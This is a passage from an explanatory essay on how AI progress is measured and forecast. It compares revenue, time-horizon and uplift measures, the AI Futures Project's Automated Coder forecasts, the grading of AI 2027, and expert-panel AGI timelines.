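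One reply is that investors pay part of the price. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, so the company spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. If investors stopped covering such losses, prices might have to rise even if no model got worse. However, the loss includes spending on research and on training future models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its answers below cost. Anthropic's operating loss was 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves much less room for such a subsidy.

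Competition also distorts prices. A price can fall because a model became cheaper to run or because its developer accepted a smaller margin to keep customers, and a price index doesn't separate the two causes. Revenue depends on rivals too. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that customers could switch to cheaper models or open-source alternatives, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. A developer could therefore improve its models and still lose revenue because rivals improved theirs more. A small lead in quality could also win most of a market, and revenue would then overstate the lead.

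The profits of firms that use AI seem closer to what people value, but competition affects them as well. Suppose an accountant charges $100 for a tax return that costs $80 to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to $50. Profit at first rises from $20 to $50. Once every accountant has the same tool, competition may push the fee down to $70, which returns profit to $20. A survey of accountants' profits would then find no effect, although every client saves $30. It would also find little if firms had only begun to reorganise their work around the tools. Finding few firms with higher profits is therefore weak evidence that the models lack ability, while finding many is better evidence of useful ability, provided the firms have separated AI's effect from other changes.

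The largest gap may be the benefits nobody pays for. If a model does $300 of work for $20, only the $20 counts as revenue, and the customer keeps the other $280 in value. METR's estimate of the cost an agent saves, as in the apple-picking example, is meant to measure this difference, but it requires a reliable human cost for every task. Some improvements have no price. Muon, a training method that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024, cut the program's training time by 21%. At METR's rate for later records, that is worth about $50,000 of human work. Developers have since used Muon to train models thousands of times larger, but sales figures don't include its value there because it is free to use.

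## How forecasts change with the measure

Forecasters often predict what AI will be able to do by extending the trend in one of these measures. The predicted date depends on the measure, the years used to estimate its trend, and the level on that measure they think a job requires. In April 2026, one well-known forecaster expected AI to be able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company by mid-2028. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from an expert panel surveyed that spring was 2050. The dates differ so much partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they were forecasting different things.

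### One year from 16 hours

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Suppose a forecaster starts from exactly 16 hours and applies METR's three doubling times, which differ only in the models that METR included:

| Doubling time | Models included | Horizon after one year | Wait for a working month (167 hours) | Wait for a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
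| 196 days | since 2019 | 58 hours | 22 months | 45 months |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 110 hours | 15 months | 30 months |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 275 hours | 10 months | 20 months |

After a year, the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest. A forecaster who used the ECI would instead add 14 or 15 points to the June 2026 score of 162.5 and get about 177. That forecast varies much less, but an employer can't use it without knowing what a model that scores 177 can do.

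Neither measure gives a date for automating a particular job without an assumption about what the job requires. If maintaining a company's payroll software requires a 50% horizon of one working month, the middle row gives a wait of 15 months. If it requires a working year, the wait is 30 months. With the ECI, the forecaster would have to guess the score at which models become good enough, because nobody can observe that score before a model does the job. The job may also depend on things that neither measure covers, such as knowing why a colleague wrote the code in an unusual way ten years ago.

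### The horizon of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes this assumption explicit. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until 2026, the group guessed the 80% time horizon such a system would need and used a computer model to calculate when AI would reach it.

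*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised these inputs in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his doubling-time estimate to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update also added new models and switched to METR's newer suite, so the published dates don't show how much each change contributed.

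A plain extrapolation gives an idea. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and counts a year as 2,000 working hours:

| Required 80% horizon | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

The faster doubling time alone brings the forecast date forward by about 18 months. The lower requirement alone brings it forward by only about 9 months, because dividing the requirement by three removes just 1.6 of the 12 remaining doublings. The earliest date in the table is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. His model gives an earlier date partly because it allows growth to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research.

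### Adding uplift and revenue

By August, the group no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) object that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen, which can change the forecast date a great deal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds two anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and gives uplift the most weight.

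Coding uplift is the number of times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the gain every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one guess at a time gives these results:

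| Change | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Uplift today of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The main attraction of this method is that the requirement now matters little. But the present value matters a great deal, and there is some evidence for each of the two extreme values in the table. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview. The value of 1.04 comes from the newly recruited developers in METR's follow-up trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. The present value is also getting harder to measure. METR reported in February that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time taken for each task is no longer a good measure of their speed.

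The growth rate of uplift is even less certain. Surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the first survey covered heavy users of the company's coding agent and the second covered a wider group of research staff.

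Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had grown. That is true if staff overstate the gain by the same proportion each time. If they instead overstate their total speed by a constant 20%, the true uplifts would have been 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain would have grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold. Because the gain is the uplift minus 1, its growth is very sensitive to small errors in the early figure.

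The group uses the ECI as an intermediate step in forecasting from revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the index rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much that company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then calculate when its revenue would reach that level. They expect revenue growth to slow, and take five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate. If an Automated Coder corresponded to ten times today's revenue, the company would reach that level in 12 months at the historical rate of about tenfold a year, and in 14 to 17 months at the forecasters' rate.

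Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because one person guessed the inputs for all three, and in the group's model all three dates depend on the same growth in computing power and algorithms. An unexpected shortage of chips, for example, would delay them all. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

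The members also adjust the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland has some evidence that such adjustments help. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger system, and he moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Since August, all the group's dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or a company slowed development, a late arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

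### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo also forecasts by checking how closely events follow *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 0.75 means that 12 months of real progress matched nine months of the scenario.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. When the graders averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, and then across them, reality was moving at 58% to 66% of the scenario's speed. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they consider less informative than direct signs of capability. Their choice is reasonable, but another careful grader could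 have reported the 84% median.

Some of the individual grades are ambiguous too. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected in one version of the group's 2025 forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace expected in the version it originally published, which contained an error. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the uplift grade was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting value. Suppose forecasters estimated uplift at 1.3 and expected it to reach 1.6 a year later, but better evidence then put the starting value at 1.1 and the new value at 1.35. The increase of 0.25 is 83% of the expected 0.3. Measured from the old starting value, the increase is only 0.05, which gets a grade of 17%.

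In August, the grade rose to between 70% and 90%, but the graders had also dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. *AI 2027* had expected the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by then, but the score reached only 74.5%. Removing such a large miss raises the average even if nothing else changes, so the higher grade doesn't show that progress sped up. The calculation still included public concern about AI, which was the worst result. In the discussion under the update by Lifland and colleagues, a participant who defended the grading conceded that this category perhaps shouldn't count, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI advances.

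At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates also assume that progress will stay at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, which is a strong assumption because the scenario speeds up sharply towards the end. A central version of the 2025 forecast puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In May, METR measured it at 3 hours and 6 minutes. To reach three weeks by December, the horizon would have to double about every 45 days.

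### An expert panel expects slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

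The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Headlines can easily omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% chance of AGI this century by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

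An Automated Coder only needs to replace one occupation at one company, so forecasts of 2028 for it and 2050 for AGI could both be right. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that system was less than two and a half years away, and differences in definition don't explain the gap of about two decades between that date and 2050.

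In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. About half of the variation would therefore have remained even if the experts had agreed perfectly on the central dates.

The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour short of the other two.

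The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. Even doubling every 196 days, the slowest of METR's three rates, would have given 3.7 hours by December, and doubling every 131 days would have given 5.8. The median expert did not expect AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks until 2030, and the median superforecaster not until 2028. At METR's slowest rate, the May figure would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts were not simply extending any of METR's trends, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

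### Forecasts that have come due

The panel also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% about two. The earlier top models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 four years early by solving three more problems than the median expert expected for 2026.

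Forecasters who expect fast progress have made mistakes in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, the publisher of a monthly newsletter. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
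|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

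The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollars, and part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey question. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall.

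Some forecasts of fast progress were wrong. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the time of the post. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours on METR's newer suite, and the author concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasters who revise a long-range date after every release are partly reacting to release schedules.

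We can't tell from any of these records whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were similarly accurate about 2025. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires can expect scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 about AI and other risks.

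### Making a forecast that can fail

The disputed grades show why a forecaster should fix the measure and the time window in advance. People could later disagree about whether "the time horizon will keep doubling every four months" came true. A better forecast would predict the longest 80% horizon on a named version of METR's suite by a named date, count cheating as failure, and state which models went into the trend. A forecaster who can't choose between doubling times of 196 and 89 days can publish the result for each. The forecast should also include a fallback in case the measure is discontinued. The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category before anyone could score the answers.

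Forecasts about observable outcomes are easier to check than forecasts about impressive-sounding milestones. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but asks for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions that people could check earlier. The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to check, because it depends on which of two things a company would rather give up, and no company is likely to face that choice. The LEAP panel's AGI question depends on the future opinions of its own members. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the institute had to revise its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented one.

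The panel also forecast a measure that is easier to observe, the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who will have a year's experience or less. The share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 and is now about 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay near that level through 2040. Anyone with the employment data can check this forecast, but a recession could lower the share as easily as AI could.

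Forecasters also need to track inputs, because a trend may depend on growth that can't continue. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, the dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations used the same pace of progress so far, so a forecaster who looked only at capability would have had no reason to make the change.

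Forecasters can easily double-count feedback, the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project used to assume that AI was not yet speeding up research noticeably. If it already is, the recent trend includes some of AI's help, and a model that adds the full effect on top will predict dates that are too early. The group corrected this in August. The trend alone doesn't show how large the correction should be, because a finite record could reflect either strong feedback or growing inputs. Forecasters also need data on feedback from inside the companies.
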